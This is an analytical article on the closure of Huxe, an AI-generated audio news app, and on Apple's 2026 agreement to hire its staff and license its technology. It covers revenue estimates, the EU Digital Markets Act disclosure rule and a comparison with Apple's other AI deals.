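Poor audio could have driven away Huxe's listeners faster than poor writing drives away a newsletter's readers. A reader can skip a dull paragraph at a glance, while a listener has to sit through it or reach for the phone to skip ahead. However, reviewers disagreed about Huxe's voices, and more liked the hosts than didn't.

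NotebookLM's popularity is evidence that many people will accept two AI hosts, at least for one recording, but it is weaker evidence that they will accept them every day. Someone who played a five-minute brief on fifty mornings would have heard more than four hours of the same manner of speaking, and an "oh, wow" that was charming in the first week could become irritating by the tenth. Huxe let people change the voices, which may have helped. Its playback records could have shown whether regular listeners switched off earlier as the weeks went by, but these records are not public either.

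### Revenue

The evidence is strongest for a lack of revenue. Huxe was still free in March 2026, and there is no sign that the company ever tried to charge for it.

Huxe may still have had money when it announced its closure. It had raised about $4.6 million, and the closing notice came roughly 18 months after the founders left Google. The size of the team isn't public. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, five people would have cost $1.5 million over that period, ten $3 million and fifteen $4.5 million. A team of fifteen would have used up nearly all the money before the company paid for any audio, while a team of ten would have left enough for perhaps another nine months.

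The founders may have concluded instead that the app would never pay for itself. Huxe had about 60,000 installations by the spring, at the high end of the estimates. If 10,000 people still used it and 5 per cent of them paid $10 a month, the company would have had 500 subscribers and $60,000 a year before app store commissions, less than a third of the assumed cost of one employee. Covering ten employees would have required almost 17,000 subscribers, more than a quarter of everyone who had ever installed the app.

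Investors often fund years of losses if an audience is growing quickly. Huxe's apparently wasn't, and the arrival of larger rivals would have made a second round of funding harder to raise. Huxe therefore most plausibly closed because of slow growth, no revenue and competition. People's reluctance to share their inboxes may have contributed to the slow growth. This explanation would be wrong if the founders had turned down a good funding offer, or if they still had plenty of money and simply preferred to do something else.

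They may also have had a better offer. In October, it emerged that Apple had wanted some of Huxe's staff.

### The agreement with Apple

On 9 October 2026, MacRumors reported that Apple had agreed to recruit employees from Huxe and license its technology, based on a filing with the European Commission (*Apple Signs Hiring and Licensing Deal With AI Podcast Startup Huxe*, 2026). According to Rechsteiner's *Apple lizenziert Technologie von KI-Audio-Startup «Huxe»* (2026), the agreement lets Apple make job offers to certain employees and gives it a non-exclusive licence to Huxe's intellectual property.

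The non-exclusive licence only lets Apple use the technology. Huxe still owns it and may license it to others, including Apple's competitors. Some coverage nevertheless described the deal as a purchase, and *Apple buys an AI app that automatically generates whole podcasts* (AppleInsider, 2026) also stated that Apple had bought the technology behind Huxe. *Apple Strikes AI Audio Deal With Huxe, Founded by Former NotebookLM Developers* (Levytam, 2026) more accurately says that the deal was not an outright acquisition.

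The published terms only allow Apple to make job offers to Huxe employees, who can decline them. This is also more limited than some reports suggested. Podnews, for example, wrote that Apple had hired "some of the team" in June.

A company can recruit a startup's engineers without licensing its software, but the code they wrote normally belongs to the startup, and they can't take it to their next job. Suppose an engineer had written the part of Huxe that keeps track of which stories a listener has already heard. A licence would let the engineer start from the original code at Apple, instead of rewriting it and risking a dispute over whether the new version reused Huxe's code.

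The licence probably covers the software Huxe built around the language and voice models, including its instructions for writing scripts, the context layer and the app's design. It can't cover the models themselves, which belonged to other companies. Apple could therefore gain much of the deal's value from the staff's knowledge of how to use the models to make a programme people want to hear.

This arrangement is often called an acqui-hire, a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Mendes (2026) used the term for Huxe in *Apple acqui-hires AI startup founded by former NotebookLM developers*. An acqui-hire suits a buyer that doesn't want the rest of the company, such as its contracts, debts or obligations to users. Apple had no obvious use for a small app that was losing money. Buying the whole company would also have made Apple responsible for any old complaints about how Huxe had handled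 people's email.

The form of the deal affects how much Huxe's investors receive. Any licence fee goes to the company, which can pass some of it on to shareholders, while salaries and signing bonuses go to the people Apple hires. Neither the total price nor the split between the licence fee and employee pay is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the investors recovered their $4.6 million.

The company itself may still exist. Podnews noted in October that Huxe's website was still visible. By contrast, DarwinAI's website and social media accounts went offline after Apple bought the Canadian AI company in 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Acquisition*. Huxe's website is weak evidence, though, because leaving a site running costs almost nothing.

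### Why the deal became public

Apple had to report the agreement because the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special obligations on the largest platform companies, which it calls gatekeepers. The Commission named Apple a gatekeeper in September 2023 because of the App Store, the iPhone's operating system and the Safari browser.

Apple challenged its designation as a gatekeeper for the App Store and the operating system, but lost in the EU's General Court on 8 July 2026 (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The ruling probably made no difference to the Huxe disclosure. Apple had informed the Commission a month earlier, and it would have remained a gatekeeper even if it had won, because its challenge did not cover Safari.

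Better Regulation's *Article 14 Obligation to inform about concentrations* sets out the rule that a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned "concentration" involving a company that provides digital services or enables the collection of data. In EU merger law, a concentration is a lasting change in who controls a company or part of one. The rule applies even when a deal is too small for merger review. Such reviews mostly depend on turnover, and Huxe's app was free, so without Article 14 Apple would probably not have had to report the deal in Europe.

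Apple reported the deal under a rule about changes of control, although it did not buy the company. The rule's definition includes part of a company, and a group of employees together with the right to use their technology could count as a part. Apple may have believed that the deal met the definition, or it may have reported the deal as a precaution. The report does not mean that Apple owns Huxe.

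The European Commission's *Questions and answers* calls the published record a "list of acquisitions", which may have misled journalists who found Huxe on it into thinking that Apple had bought the company.

Article 14 requires Apple to inform the Commission, but doesn't require it to wait for approval. The Commission passes the information to member states' competition authorities and must publish a list of the deals once a year, according to the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 5 - 15)*. It publishes only a non-confidential summary of each deal, which would explain why reporters learned the general terms but not the price or the employees' names.

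The four months between June and October look like an ordinary delay. In January 2026, Apple reported a similar agreement with Animato, a startup that made virtual avatars, and the press found out in May, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Apple*. There is no reason to think that Apple or the Commission took special care to keep the Huxe deal quiet.

### What the dates show

Reporters disagree about what happened on 9 June. Bergmann (2026), in *Apple holt sich Team und Technik des KI-Startups Huxe*, says Apple concluded the agreement that day. Rechsteiner and iTouch.hu's *Apple új AI podcast partnerrel, a Huxe-szal szövetkezik* (2026) say Apple informed the Commission that day.

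Rechsteiner's version is more likely, because the Commission's list is based on what gatekeepers have reported. Under Article 14, they must report a deal after concluding the agreement but before putting it into effect. Apple may have signed and reported on the same day, in which case Bergmann is right too. Otherwise, the agreement was signed before 9 June, and possibly before Huxe's closing notice.

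| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Huxe announces its closure and leaves the app stores | 19 |
| 28 May | The service ends | 12 |
| 29 May | Huxe is due to delete all user data | 11 |
| 9 June | Apple informs the Commission, according to Rechsteiner | 0 |

Apple and Huxe probably began talks before 21 May, but no one involved has said when. If Apple first contacted Huxe after the closing notice, it had 19 days to assess the technology, choose the employees it wanted and negotiate a licence. That would have been quick, though possible with a small startup, particularly one whose staff would soon be available.

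Even if they did start earlier, Apple may not have caused the closure. The founders could have decided to close the app and then looked for a company that would take the team, or Apple could have persuaded them with an offer to close an app they would otherwise have kept running. "Moving on to new things" fits both accounts. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the founders were still trying to raise money or planning new features when Apple approached them.

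Apple's earlier agreement with Prompt AI shows that a hiring deal and a shutdown can happen together. 9to5Mac, citing CNBC, wrote that Prompt would discontinue its app, Seemour, and tell users that it would delete their data. Prompt had been struggling to find a sustainable business model, and Elon Musk's companies xAI and Neuralink had recently approached it. Huxe's closure followed much the same pattern, but a startup with no revenue might close its app and delete its data without any deal.

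If Huxe kept to its timetable, it had deleted all user data 11 days before Apple reported the agreement. Apple was not supposed to put the deal into effect until it had reported it, so it should have received no emails, listening histories or other personal information from Huxe. But outsiders have only Huxe's word that it deleted the data.

### Apple's plans and the founders' next jobs

Apple has not said what it wants from Huxe. Chawake (2026) suggested one use in the headline *Apple’s Huxe deal could pave the way for AI-generated podcasts*. Bergmann thought that audio would suit voice assistants such as Siri, but acknowledged that Apple's plans were unknown. Neither suggestion is based on information from inside Apple.

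A daily brief would make some sense as an iPhone feature. Many owners already keep their email and appointments in Apple's apps, so they would not have to give an unfamiliar company access to their inbox. Apple could also add the brief through a software update instead of waiting for people to find it in an app store. These advantages would have helped Huxe, but they are not evidence that Apple is planning such a feature.

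Huxe's staff also had experience that Apple might want for other projects. Huxe had built its whole product on other companies' models, and Bergmann mentions that Apple depends on Google for AI. That experience would be useful to almost any team that relies on an outside model, so Apple might assign the staff to Siri, podcasts or something unrelated to audio.

Apple's plans for the technology and people it takes on are often unclear. When it took on invrs.io, a maker of AI tools for designing optical components, 9to5Mac listed cameras, displays and sensors as possible uses but could not say what Apple planned to do with the tools or with Schubert, who also joined Apple.

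It is not known whether Martin, Spielman or Hughes went to Apple. Rechsteiner wrote on 9 October that the filing did not identify the employees who could receive offers or show whether anyone had accepted one. Bergmann still had no names on 4 November. The founders would be the obvious hires, since much of the interest in Huxe came from their work on NotebookLM, but Apple may have been more interested in lesser-known engineers. Martin had described herself as someone who likes starting things, which is a reason to doubt that she would stay long at a company of Apple's size, but she may still have joined.

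### Apple's other AI deals

Mendes counted Huxe as at least the fourth AI-related deal that Apple had disclosed in 2026. Mendes (2026) reported in *Apple acquires AI startup that lets musicians rework recorded music* that another followed ten days later, the acquisition of Samplab, a Swiss startup.

| Company | What Apple obtained | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Pointable | Certain assets, and certain employees in North America | May 2025 |
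| Animato | The right to make job offers, a non-exclusive licence and patent applications | May 2026 |
| Huxe | The right to make job offers and a non-exclusive licence | October 2026 |
| Samplab | The company, according to Mendes | October 2026 |

Bergmann described the Huxe agreement as a third kind of Apple deal, alongside multibillion-dollar purchases and quiet purchases of small companies. But Apple had already used almost the same terms for Animato. The main difference is that Apple also acquired Animato's patent applications. None of the reports mentions patents for Huxe. The company may not have applied for any, or Apple may have decided that the licence was enough.

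Apple had made similar deals before 2026. Comte (2025), writing for the regulatory news service MLex, called Pointable Apple's sixth AI-related acquisition since December 2023, or about one every three months. The rate was slightly higher in 2026, with at least four disclosures between January and early October, but the two counts may define an AI deal differently. Disclosure dates also lag behind the deals, as they did with Animato.

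Other deals don't help much in estimating what Apple paid for its agreement with Huxe. Bergmann puts the price of Q.ai, another AI startup, at about $2 billion, more than 400 times the total Huxe had raised. Apple bought Q.ai outright, but its agreement with Huxe, made after the app had closed, gave it permission to use some software and to offer people jobs.
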